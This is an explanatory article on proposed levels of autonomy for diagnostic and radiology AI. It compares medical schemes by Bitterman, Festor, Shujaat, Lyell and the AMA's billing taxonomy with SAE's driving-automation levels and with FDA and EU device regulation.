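# Proposed levels of autonomy for diagnostic and radiology AI

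## How a scan is read, and how the driving levels work

An autonomy scale for diagnostic AI ranks software in levels by how much of a diagnosis it performs without a clinician. Clinicians and researchers have proposed these scales since about 2018, many of them for radiology, the specialty that reads medical images. A typical scale runs from the clinician doing all the work to the software doing all of it. Most are modeled on the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued in 2014. Regulators who decide whether a medical product may be sold use different categories, based on the product's purpose and how much harm it could do.

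Any scale of this kind divides a job between a person and a machine, so the place to start is the job.

### The steps of a reading

Suppose a 63-year-old former smoker has been coughing for a month and his family doctor sends him for a chest X-ray. A radiographer (in North America, a technologist) stands him against a detector plate, asks him to breathe in and hold his breath, and takes the picture. This step is called acquisition. The radiographer then checks the quality of the image by looking at whether both lungs are fully in the frame and whether the man stood straight and breathed in deeply enough. If the top of one lung is missing, the radiographer retakes the picture. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review article, counts both tasks as critical work that comes before the radiologist's, though they are easy to overlook in discussions of machines that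 "read" scans.

The image now joins a worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. When the radiologist opens it, she looks for anything that should not be there and sees a faint round spot in the upper part of the right lung. This step is called detection. The next is characterisation, in which she works out what the spot might be. She measures it at 14 millimetres, notes a ragged edge and no calcium, and finds no trace of it on an X-ray the man had three years earlier. A smooth, calcified spot that had not changed in years would probably be the scar of an old infection, but this one could be a cancer. Considering the finding together with the man's cough and smoking, she concludes that he needs a CT scan, which shows the lung in cross-section.

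She then writes the report, with the finding, the conclusion and the recommendation, and signs it. Sign-off means that a named clinician accepts responsibility for a report and releases it. The report helps the man only if someone reads it and acts on it. The family doctor does this by reading the report, telephoning him and booking the CT.

An experienced radiologist may run several of these steps together in a single glance, but they are worth separating because each can fail on its own. A radiologist who never sees the spot has made an error of detection, and one who sees it but takes it for a scar has made an error of characterisation. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that human errors are often perceptual or come from fatigue and distraction, while software more often goes wrong on cases unlike those it was trained on, or because it lacks clinical context.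 The case for having a person and a program work together is that their errors overlap only partly.

Software can also take over the steps separately. One program might move the man's X-ray up the queue. Others might circle the spot, measure it and compare it with the older image, or draft the text of the report. The review also describes a program that runs after the radiologist has dictated her report, compares the report with what it detected in the image, and alerts her only where the two disagree. All of these are "AI for chest X-rays", but they leave the radiologist with very different amounts of work.

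### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader, human or machine, distinguishes diseased cases from healthy ones. Sensitivity is the percentage of diseased cases the reader flags, and specificity is the percentage of healthy cases the reader clears.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 chest X-rays show lung cancer, and a program flags 18 of the 20 and clears 882 of the other 980. Its sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%, and its specificity is 882/980, also 90%. It also raises 98 false alarms, so only about one in six of the 116 X-rays it flags shows cancer. Two of the 884 X-rays it clears are from patients who have the disease.

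The same error rates can do different amounts of harm, depending on whether a radiologist also reads the images. If she reads all 1,000, the false alarms take up her time, but she has a chance to catch the two missed cancers. If nobody looks at the cleared images, two people with cancer are wrongly reassured.

Most programs produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Human readers face the same trade-off. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a prostate MRI study in which 61 readers assessed 360 examinations with and without AI assistance. At one commonly used threshold, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% with AI, and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. Even with AI, they missed very few significant cancers only by flagging about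 half of the examinations that showed none.

### Six levels of driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, contains the current definitions of the driving levels. SAE's committee largely adopted a set of levels from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth for full automation. A revision of the standard's international version has been under way since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN.

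The committee first defined the job, the "dynamic driving task", as the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, speeding up and braking, watching the road and responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes deciding where to go and when. The committee then separated the levels with four questions about this job. The question about steering and braking also distinguishes systems that do one from systems that do both.

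| Level | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road and responds? | Who is the fallback? | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person, ready to take over | Limited |
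| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The fallback is the person or system that takes over when the driving system fails or leaves its operating conditions. Those conditions, which the standard calls the "operational design domain", are the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the manufacturer designed the system. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front while the driver steers, is Level 1. A system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams and hands control back to a person when the traffic clears is Level 3. A driverless taxi confined to one city centre is Level 4 if it can deal with its own failures, for instance by pulling over, parking and calling for help. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in that the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically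 skilled person could, so a white-out snowstorm may still stop it.

A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, and one car may have several features at different levels. SAE International asks for the level and the operating conditions together, since "Level 4" alone could mean automated parking or a motorway journey. Eliot (2020) adapts J3016 to the work of lawyers in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, and regards the operating conditions as the subtle but vital part of the design. Without them, a scheme would have to treat a whole field as either automated or not.

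Blind-spot warnings and automatic emergency braking are both Level 0 features. The warnings only inform the driver, and emergency braking acts only momentarily, so neither performs any part of the driving on a sustained basis. Much radiology software, like a blind-spot warning, only issues alerts.

### The break between Levels 2 and 3

SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), a summary sheet for the first edition, calls the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 a key distinction. The two levels can look alike to a passenger because in both, the car holds its lane, keeps its distance and brakes without help.

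At Level 2, the system can recognise only some of the things that happen on a road, and the driver has to notice the rest. She supervises by watching both the traffic and the system, and corrects the system's errors without waiting for an alarm. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, its own performance and the limits of its operating conditions, and the person may attend to something else. The standard calls her a "fallback-ready user", someone able to drive and receptive to a request to take over. SAE International compares this receptivity to the way people notice a fire alarm when it rings, even though they had not been monitoring it. When a Level 3 system detects a failure or nears its limits, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while she takes over. She must also react to faults that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre, whether or not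 the system alerts her.

At Level 4 the system never needs the driver, so a car that can usually bring itself to a safe stop but depends on a person where the road has no hard shoulder is still at Level 3.

Carmakers have found the step from Level 2 to Level 3 expensive. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above, while the driver remains responsible at Level 2. This is a generalisation, since laws differ between countries, but it fits what the companies have done. Until recently, Mercedes-Benz and BMW limited their Level 3 systems, which cost €6,000 to €7,000, to good weather, speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour and approved German motorways. BMW is discontinuing its system in this year's revision of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. Both companies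 are concentrating on hands-free systems, sold as "Level 2+", that leave the driver responsible.

### A description, without requirements

SAE International's J3016 rules out fractional and qualified levels, such as Level 2+, because they make it unclear who does what. Its levels are "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal", and the document "imposes no requirements". The levels' stated purposes are to clarify the driver's role, help lawmakers settle what a rule covers, give engineers a framework for specifications, and provide a common shorthand. A feature that sometimes relies on a remote person as its fallback is not Level 4, but that classification does not imply that the feature is unsafe.

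The manufacturer assigns the level based on the system's design. SAE International holds that no test or set of tests can establish the level, because it reflects the roles the designers gave to the person and the system. A person who falls asleep at the wheel while a Level 3 system is engaged is still the fallback-ready user, despite failing in that role. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even when a test driver sits in it ready to brake. So a driving level doesn't measure how well the person or the system performs, and it has no equivalent of sensitivity or specificity.

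SAE International calls the level numbers nominal, meaning that they serve as names and not as a ranking, and denies that Level 4 is "better" or more advanced than Level 2. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer.

Few people outside the committee use the levels this way. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) observes that people still treat them as an ordered ladder, and cites critics who think the scheme itself encourages the belief that more automation is better. It also cites a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 car had reached the European market. The paper's own new evidence is thin, consisting of a three-hour workshop with seven experts and some desk research. But it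 unintentionally illustrates the confusion by giving lane-keeping assistance as an example of a Level 1 system, although J3016 lists it among the features outside the levels.

SAE International also avoids the word "autonomous", arguing that people use it inconsistently and that even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands. Those who borrowed the levels for medicine have been less careful. For example, Eliot reproduces an early scheme for medical robots in which five of the six level names contain "autonomy".

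A government can still attach duties to a descriptive scale by using its levels to define which systems a rule covers. In August 2026, China's industry ministry released a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems, which takes effect in July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human.

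### How a diagnostic device reaches the market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most imaging software goes through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the governing statute, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on sale, called the predicate. If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new type of device with its own controls, and later manufacturers can use that device as their predicate. Devices in the highest-risk class need premarket approval, a more demanding review.

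The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs a diagnosis generally falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. For these classes, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, assesses the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer may then put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the Union without approval from a central European agency.

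Both systems start from a device's intended use, which is the manufacturer's legal statement of what the device is for, on whom it is used, and who acts on its output. For example, a program might circle the spot on the former smoker's X-ray for a radiologist to check. If the same program released reports with no radiologist involved, its intended use would be different, and the manufacturer would have to justify the new use even if the code were the same.

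## A five-level scale for medical AI in general

In 2020, Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak proposed a five-level scale for all medical AI in *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, an article in The Lancet Digital Health. They grade a system by how independently its makers intend it to work, much as regulators start from intended use. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a summary from their research group at Harvard Medical School, describes the scale as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

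The older division was between assistive AI, which helps a clinician decide, and autonomous AI, which decides without one. Both categories are broad. A program that circles the spot on the former smoker's X-ray is assistive. So is one that estimates a 70% chance of cancer and recommends a CT scan, though a radiologist who accepts that estimate relies on the program for much more of her decision. A program that reports X-rays on its own is autonomous whether it can refer doubtful ones to a radiologist nearby or runs in a clinic with no radiologist within 200 kilometres.

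Bitterman, Aerts and Mak split these two groups into levels according to who monitors and responds to medical events, what backup decision-maker is available, and how specific the system is to a clinical domain, a health system and a population. All three criteria have counterparts in driving. Monitoring and responding to medical events, for example, is like watching the road and reacting to it. A program can notice a new shadow on a lung and leave the response to a doctor.

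The backup corresponds to the fallback, and the scale adds the useful condition that the backup must be available as well as expected. A hospital may name a night-time radiologist as the backup for a program that reads head scans. If she covers four hospitals and takes an hour to answer, a patient with a bleed in the brain has no backup in practice. Specificity corresponds to the operating conditions. A program may be meant only for adults' chest X-rays from one hospital network, or for anyone anywhere. The wider claim is much harder to support because diseases, scanners and patients vary from place to place.

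Bitterman, Aerts and Mak want developers to test a system first as an assistive tool and then in a supervised pilot, even if the goal is for it to work alone. They doubt that any system will safely reach Level 5, the top of the scale, in the near future.

Testing a program as an assistant before testing it alone protects patients, but success as an assistant is weak evidence that it can work autonomously. A radiologist who reads alongside the program catches some of its mistakes, so a trial of the two together can go well even if the program alone would have missed cancers. To measure the program's own accuracy, investigators have to record its answers before the radiologist corrects them and compare those answers with the eventual diagnoses.

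### Levels for clinical decision systems

A year later, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) took a safety engineering approach in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*. These clinicians and computer scientists at Imperial College London and the University of York asked what evidence of safety a system needs at each level of autonomy. They also use five levels, but number them from 0 to 4 and illustrate them with cars and with software that sets drug doses.

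| Level | What the AI does | Example in driving | Example in drug dosing | Who decides and bears responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Driver has no assistance | Standard care | Human |
| 1 | Suggests decisions | Satellite navigation suggests a direction | Clinicians can see a recommendation | Human |
| 2 | Decides, under permanent human oversight | Car follows its lane while the driver's hands stay on the wheel | AI changes doses while doctors continually check | Human |
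| 3 | Decides without continuous oversight, with human backup | Car asks the person behind the wheel for help | AI changes doses and alerts humans when it is very uncertain | AI |
| 4 | Decides with no human backup | Car has no driving controls | AI changes doses with no human backup | AI |

Level 0, ordinary care without AI, is the baseline. AI is meant to improve on that care, so Festor and colleagues want investigators to measure performance and safety against it. Level 1 demands little of the software, because the clinical team should be able to work without it and a malfunction should make little difference to their decisions. This assumes that clinicians treat the software's suggestions as optional. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own better evidence, would make a Level 1 error more harmful than the scheme implies.

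Level 3 adds a technical requirement. Because nobody is watching continuously, the system must detect when its own output may be wrong and alert a person early enough for them to respond. A system that assigns high confidence to a wrong output will not send that alert. The paper's clinical example is a mechanical ventilator that adapts to the patient while gradually withdrawing breathing support. In radiology, the equivalent would be a program that detects when an X-ray is unlike the ones it was trained on.

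The responsibility column is less satisfactory. It assigns responsibility to "AI" at Levels 3 and 4, but software cannot pay damages or lose a medical licence, so some person or company has to answer for it. Festor and colleagues do not say whether that should be the manufacturer, the hospital or the doctor who chose to use the system.

The scale's levels also don't all match the driving levels with the same numbers, even though it uses cars as examples. Satellite navigation, its example of Level 1, would be Level 0 in J3016 because choosing a route isn't part of the driving task. Levels 2 and 3 match fairly well. A Level 4 system handles every situation within its defined scope of use, which is close to SAE International's Level 4, so the scale has no level for a system that works everywhere.

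In 2021, Festor and colleagues called Level 4 unrealistic for both cars and drug dosing. Citing an earlier review of medical AI, they also questioned whether it would ever be desirable in healthcare. How far off Level 4 is depends on the scope of the task. It is much easier to reach for a program that answers one narrow diagnostic question than for one that manages a patient with a severe infection. This follows from Festor and colleagues' point that one can assess a system's level only in relation to its environment and tasks. They add that the same level can carry very different risks, since a machine that mows a lawn badly does less damage than one that steers a car badly.

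Festor and colleagues assign Level 1 to FDA-authorised programs that detect strokes on CT scans and alert doctors, because these programs only support human decisions. They assign Level 2 to experimental systems that control sedation during surgery. An anaesthetist sets the sedation target, the system adjusts the drug's flow to meet it, and the anaesthetist can take over at any moment.

Level 2 suits an infusion better than a diagnosis. A dose changes from minute to minute, so a doctor can watch and correct it before it does much harm. A radiology report has its effect once someone acts on it. If a radiologist checks the program's conclusion a day after the report goes out, the family doctor may already have told the patient that his lungs are clear. If she checks it beforehand, the program is only making a suggestion, which is Level 1.

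Festor and colleagues also use "autonomy" in a sense that has little to do with supervision. They argue that autonomy arises when a system doesn't work directly to a precise human specification. Their example is the AI Clinician, which some of them had developed to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. It uses reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of decisions with the best long-run result instead of copying what doctors did. They think the potential of such systems to intervene on patients is a reason to count them as autonomous. But if the AI Clinician only displays a recommended dose, it is at Level 1 on their scale.

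The learning method affects the evidence available for evaluating a system. Most diagnostic software learns from examples that people have labelled, so investigators can compare its answers with an accepted one, such as a biopsy result. Sepsis has no agreed best treatment to use for comparison. Researchers cannot let the software experiment on patients, and they lack realistic simulators for training it. A dose may also change blood pressure at once and kidney function days later, which makes it hard to tell which decision caused which result. These differences do not depend on whether a doctor is watching, so two systems at the same level can need very different safety cases.

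### Grading each function separately

Later schemes have kept ordered levels but changed what is graded. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* (Shujaat, 2026) grades the separate functions of a product from L0 to L5.

| Level | What the system may do | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, Human-Controlled | Store or display information | Everything else |
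| L1, Assistive | Highlight findings, automate charting | Supervises continuously |
| L2, Advisory | Recommend a diagnosis or plan | Approves or rejects each recommendation |
| L3, Conditional Autonomy | Carry out a predefined task | Starts the task, watches and can interrupt |
| L4, High Autonomy | Plan and run a workflow of several steps | Reviews checkpoints and exceptions |
| L5, Full Operational Autonomy | Perceive, decide and act from end to end | Takes little part in real time; institutions oversee |

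One label per product would be misleading because a product's functions can be at different levels. In dental implant surgery, a program outlines the jaw and nearby structures on a scan, and the dentist confirms the outlines. This function is at L2. After she approves the implant's position, a robot guides the drill along the planned path while she watches, ready to stop it. This function is at L3. The outlining software must be shown to produce accurate outlines, while the robot must be shown to stop when told to, to be properly supervisable by its operator, and to keep a record of what it did. SAE International also assigns levels to features rather than whole cars, so Shujaat is partly restoring a practice that the looser medical adaptations had dropped.

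He replaces the operational design domain with a "clinical operating domain", which specifies the setting, the type of imaging, the category of patient, the procedure, the contraindications and a "reversibility window", the period in which a clinician can still undo what the system has done. The reversibility window is a good addition with no obvious counterpart in the driving standard. A dentist can revise a plan for moving teeth with plastic aligners but cannot put back bone that a drill has removed. The category of patient matters because a system that works safely in adults may need closer supervision or a narrower domain in a children's clinic, where patients move during imaging, their jaws are growing and they have a mixture of milk and adult teeth.

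Shujaat places the main division between levels at L3, where software begins to act on the patient or the clinic's systems instead of only informing someone. The dentist authorises the goal and the software carries it out. He considers inattention the main risk at this level, because a dentist who can interrupt the software may not notice when she should.

Readers who know the driving levels could easily misread this scale. A dentist who watches the drill continuously and can stop it is doing what a driver does at Level 2, not Level 3. SAE International's Level 5 has no limits on operating conditions, whereas Shujaat's L5 has the tightest limits of all his levels. His example is a hypothetical mobile unit that diagnoses and performs simple treatment in remote areas, which could be at Level 4 at most by the driving standard's logic.

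The emphasis on action also makes diagnosis hard to classify. Shujaat classifies each function by the highest degree of execution that clinicians have delegated to it. Drilling is plainly execution. Sending a patient home with a normal result is less clearly so, although a wrong result could do more harm than many procedures. Raters using his checklist must decide whether the system can "independently execute a clinical action", and two careful raters could disagree about software that reports an X-ray by itself.

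Shujaat warns that more autonomy is not necessarily better and that risk need not rise with the level. His checklist fits that warning poorly, since it matches low levels with highly reversible failures and L5 with potentially irreversible ones. A rater assessing a simple L4 scheduling program, or an L3 drill that could permanently damage a nerve, would get different levels from different rows of the checklist. Shujaat says delegated execution determines the level in such cases.

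His advice on testing develops the gradual approach that Bitterman, Aerts and Mak recommended. Developers of L1 and L2 systems would first test them on stored images with expert answers, and would also study how people use the software, including how readily they defer to it. Before moving up to L3, a system would run in "shadow mode", producing outputs alongside clinicians' decisions without affecting care. This avoids the problem with assistive testing, because clinicians never see the output and so cannot correct its mistakes. Studies of L3 systems would then follow real patients and count interruptions, and L4 systems would need evidence on complications and long-term results.

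### Ladders for clinical agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through several steps, often using other programs, without waiting for an instruction at each step. A clinical agent might read a referral, retrieve an old scan, run a measurement tool and draft a recommendation. Proposals for grading agents have to consider how much an agent does on its own initiative, an issue that hardly arises for a program that analyzes one image and returns one answer.

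*BehaviorSFT* (2025), a paper on training clinical agents to be more or less proactive, borrows the driving levels most directly. It keeps the numbers 0 to 5, several of the names and the term "operational design domain". At its Level 3, Conditional Automation, the agent may suggest possible diagnoses, recommend the next test or point out gaps in a care plan. At Level 4, it may work for extended periods without human oversight, adjusting a drug dose within set limits or sorting patients by urgency.

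At Level 3 in *BehaviorSFT*, the clinician monitors both the AI and the clinical situation, whereas at Level 3 in driving, the system does the monitoring. An agent that suggests diagnoses to a doctor who is watching everything would fit Level 1 or 2 of Festor and colleagues' scale, but here it has the same label as a car whose driver may look away. A hospital manager who relied on the driving analogy could conclude that the agent needs less supervision than its designers assumed.

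*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) presents another six-level version, which describes each level by the AI's role. The AI has no role at Level 0, and at Levels 1 to 5 it is a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, respectively. These roles are easy to remember but hard to apply. For example, the description of Level 3, "AI working alongside humans", doesn't specify who notices an error or who takes over after one. Level 2 is clearer about the clinician's job, which is to confirm what the AI does.

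*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has only three levels, and it separates the lower two by how much initiative the agent takes. At Level 1, the agent responds to requests, such as outlining an organ or filling in part of a report template, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, it breaks a task into parts and chooses its own tools, but a clinician still reviews the result before anyone acts on it. This review is different because the clinician has to judge a conclusion that rests on a chain of choices she didn't make. She might not notice, for example, that the agent compared the new X-ray with another patient's old one, because the final paragraph could still read well.

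At Level 3 the agent handles everything from checking image quality to diagnosis, reporting and follow-up appointments, with "minimal human oversight" and a way to pass exceptions to people. The gap between Levels 2 and 3 is large. A system that releases only plainly normal scans and leaves the rest to radiologists does more than Level 2 allows but much less than Level 3 describes.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting four things separately instead of a single number: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without human input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. It says a single label can hide important differences between systems. But the review still sorts autonomy into low, assistant, task-based and high, according to who holds the authority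 to decide.

### Evidence that the levels work

The case for these scales rests almost entirely on argument and example. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak offered theirs as a proposal. Festor and colleagues apply their levels to a handful of systems but do not test whether other people would apply them the same way. Shujaat acknowledges that his framework has had no empirical validation or formal process of expert consensus, and he leaves the study of agreement between raters to future work. He also wrote the framework alone, whereas a committee wrote the driving standard.

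Testing agreement would be cheap. A researcher could give several clinicians and engineers the same descriptions of 100 products and have each person assign the levels independently. The usual measure for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 products into L1 and L2, each puts half in each level, and they agree on 70. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With more levels, a weighted kappa counts a disagreement between L1 and L5 as worse than one between L1 and L2.

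Raters will probably have difficulty telling L1 from L2, the lower levels where most diagnostic software sits. Shujaat lists programs that detect and annotate findings on dental X-rays under L1, and programs that detect tooth decay under L2. L1 software is meant to point at something and L2 software to analyse it, but a box around a dark patch on a tooth does some of both. Shujaat acknowledges that an example may span neighbouring levels depending on how a clinic uses it. His checklist does little to separate the two, since neither level permits the software to act and both always require the clinician's approval. Raters would have to decide whether failures are "highly" or "usually" reversible, and whether the dentist exercises "direct continuous control" or "active review".

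Even perfect agreement would show only that people understand the labels. If regulators are to use the levels to decide how strictly to treat a product, the levels should also help predict harm. Testing this requires comparing errors and injuries across systems at different levels, while adjusting for how dangerous the task is. Neither Festor and colleagues nor Shujaat reports such a comparison.

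## Schemes with three classes, and the one used for billing codes

Two other schemes sort medical AI into three classes and do not copy the driving levels. Researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney built one to describe products already on the American market. They also measured how well two raters agreed when using it, which neither Festor and colleagues nor Shujaat had done. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, built the other for its billing codes, where software companies and insurers now use it.

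### The labels of 49 devices

For *How machine learning is embedded to support clinician decision making* (2021), David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and colleagues looked for machine learning devices that manufacturers intended for clinicians and the FDA had approved by February 2020. They could not search the FDA's databases directly for machine learning, so they searched the internet, found 137 candidates and kept 49, of which 42 worked on images.

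They first recorded how far each device went towards a decision. Four only improved the data, for example by removing noise from an MRI scan. Fourteen analysed it, as a program does when it measures the spot on the former smoker's X-ray. Twenty-nine selected a decision, such as whether a spot is suspicious, and two carried a decision out. The researchers then classified the devices by how independently each one worked.

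| Class | What the device does | What the clinician does | Example | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Supplies information or a decision that overlaps with the clinician's own work | Confirms or rejects it, and decides | Marking possible cancers on breast images | 23 |
| Autonomous information | Supplies information that the clinician need not confirm | Uses it in making a decision | Measuring lung volume on a scan | 12 |
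| Autonomous decision | Decides the clinical task | Acts on the decision, unless the device does so itself | Flagging a scan for suspected stroke | 14 |

A device's class depends heavily on its label. The labels of the 23 assistive devices either made the clinician responsible for the final decision or limited reliance on the output. One label read, "Patient management decisions should not be made solely on the results." Six devices reported whether a whole case showed disease, and five of them were assistive because their labels had such limits. The exception was IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease. Measurement devices were split about evenly between the assistive and autonomous information classes. Two programs could therefore make the same measurement but fall into different classes because of one sentence in the label.

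Lyell and colleagues warn that such a sentence does not show whether a device is trustworthy. The manufacturer may have included it because the law reserves diagnosis to clinicians, or to settle who is liable for an error. It also requires the clinician to check the software's work as well as do her own.

Clinicians may not check the software's output well. Automation bias can lead them to miss a disease that the software missed (an omission error) or to order needless tests because of a false alarm (a commission error). The FDA's file on OsteoDetect, a fracture-detection program, lists the risk that users might trust the absence of a mark and look less carefully at the X-ray. Greater accuracy does not remove the problem, because people check a machine less when it is usually right. Lyell and colleagues suggest that a device may be less helpful if clinicians must double-check its output than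 if they can act on it directly. Their study covers only what the labels require, so it cannot show how often clinicians check the output.

Two raters, Lyell and Magrabi, classified the devices independently. Their intraclass correlation, a measure on which 1 means complete agreement, was 0.97 for the three classes but only 0.7 for the four stages of decision-making. Raters probably find it easier to look for a disclaimer than to judge where analysis ends and a decision begins. Lyell and Magrabi had helped to develop the classes, so other people might agree less often.

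The order of the classes is less settled. The 2021 paper ranked assistive devices lowest. In *AI technologies and their application in health care settings*, a talk at a workshop for device regulators, Magrabi (2022) put autonomous information first and assistive second. She sorted devices by whether they automated information or decisions, and by whether the user could verify the output and rely on it. Both orders are defensible, because a single ranking has to favour either independence or closeness to a diagnosis. A program that measures lung volume without anyone checking it is more independent than one that marks a suspected cancer for a radiologist to confirm, but the second goes further towards a diagnosis.

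The top class also mixes very different products. Most of its 14 devices were triage programs, which move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue. They count as autonomous because nobody has to approve the new order, although a radiologist still reads every scan. The class also includes IDx-DR, whose result a family doctor can act on without interpreting the photographs. If a triage program misses a stroke, a radiologist may still find it when the scan's turn comes, but a patient whom IDx-DR wrongly clears may go home without anyone else having looked at the photographs. Festor and colleagues put stroke-alert programs at only Level 1.

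The counts are also old. *Role of AI in clinical decision-making* extended the method to 104 devices approved between May 2021 and April 2023, of which 103 came through the 510(k) route and 81 supported diagnosis. The FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by December 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

### Classes for billing codes

Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) is the American Medical Association's (AMA's) list of more than 11,000 codes for medical services. An American doctor who reads an X-ray puts the matching code on the claim, and the insurer uses it to decide what to pay. The AMA published the first edition in 1966 after insurers asked for help because there were no standard terms, and the federal agency that ran Medicare adopted the codes in 1983, according to *Making Sense of the 2026 Centers for Medicare and Medicaid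 Services (CMS) Radiation Oncology Treatment Delivery Codes*.

A code's value depends partly on the physician's work: the time, skill, effort and judgement it takes, and the stress of putting a patient at risk. This is harder to calculate when software does some of the work. An AMA working group therefore wrote a taxonomy of AI services, and the CPT Editorial Panel, the physician-led body that controls the codes, adopted it in September 2021. It took effect in January 2022 as Appendix S of the code book.

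Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain the design in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*. Several of them had a commercial interest in it. Manufacturers can sell software more easily if hospitals can bill for it. Affiliations on the paper include Philips, the insurer Aetna, and Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR. Richard Frank, who co-chaired the working group, was also chief medical officer of the scanner maker Siemens Healthineers, as Robeznieks reported in *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI payment*.

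The definitions in the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025) remain in force until the end of 2026. The example below of an assistive service comes from Frank and colleagues.

| Class | What the software does with the data | Who interprets and reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Detects clinically relevant data, without analysis or conclusions | Physician | Computer-aided detection on mammograms |
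| Augmentative | Analyses or quantifies data to give a clinically meaningful output | Physician | Estimating coronary blood flow from a CT scan |
| Autonomous | Interprets data and reaches its own conclusions | Software | Examining retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease |

The coronary example shows why the middle class exists. A physician can see a narrowed artery on a CT scan but cannot easily tell how much it restricts blood flow. The software estimates this as a number, which she uses in her report. A single code can describe both the software's analysis and the physician's work. For example, AAPC, an association of medical coders, lists a code for assessing cardiac risk from the fat around blood vessels. Its wording includes "augmentative software analysis" as well as interpretation and report by a physician.

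A program that circles the spot on the former smoker's X-ray would be assistive. *Valuing diagnostic AI*, a separate payment proposal that borrows the three classes, uses almost the same example. It also counts triage as assistive, although Lyell and colleagues put triage in their top class. The two schemes measure different things. Triage is assistive in the payment proposal because the radiologist still has to read the whole scan, and it is in Lyell and colleagues' top class because she does not have to approve the order of her queue.

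The autonomous class has three levels, which differ in what the physician must do to accept or contest the result.

| Level | What the software does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| I | Offers a diagnosis or options for managing the patient | Must act before anything happens |
| II | Initiates diagnosis or management, with an alert or a chance to override | Can stop it, and may have to act to put it into effect |
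| III | Initiates management | Must take the initiative to contest it |

Suppose a program adjusts a patient's insulin. At Level I, it proposes a new dose, which takes effect only if the physician agrees. At Level II, it warns the physician before changing the dose and gives her a chance to cancel. At Level III, it changes the dose, and the physician has to notice and step in if she disagrees.

"Autonomous" is a misleading name for Level I, since the physician still decides what happens to the patient. Festor and colleagues would put the same software at their Level 1. The billing scheme classifies it as autonomous because it does the interpretation a physician would otherwise bill for.

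### The 2026 revision

The Editorial Panel accepted new definitions in May 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. Applicants and reviewers had found the boundary between assistive and augmentative unclear, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. For example, *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* lists an existing "assistive" code for software that ranks cancer drugs for a particular patient, though ranking drugs is hard to describe as detection without analysis.

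The AMA's revised *CPT Appendix S* separates assistive from augmentative software by whether the software produces a "derived parameter", a number or category such as a score, an index or a classification. Only augmentative software produces one, and its output must go beyond adding, averaging or measuring the input. The developer should also validate the output by showing that it is equivalent to a measure already in clinical use or, if it is new, that it affects how physicians manage patients.

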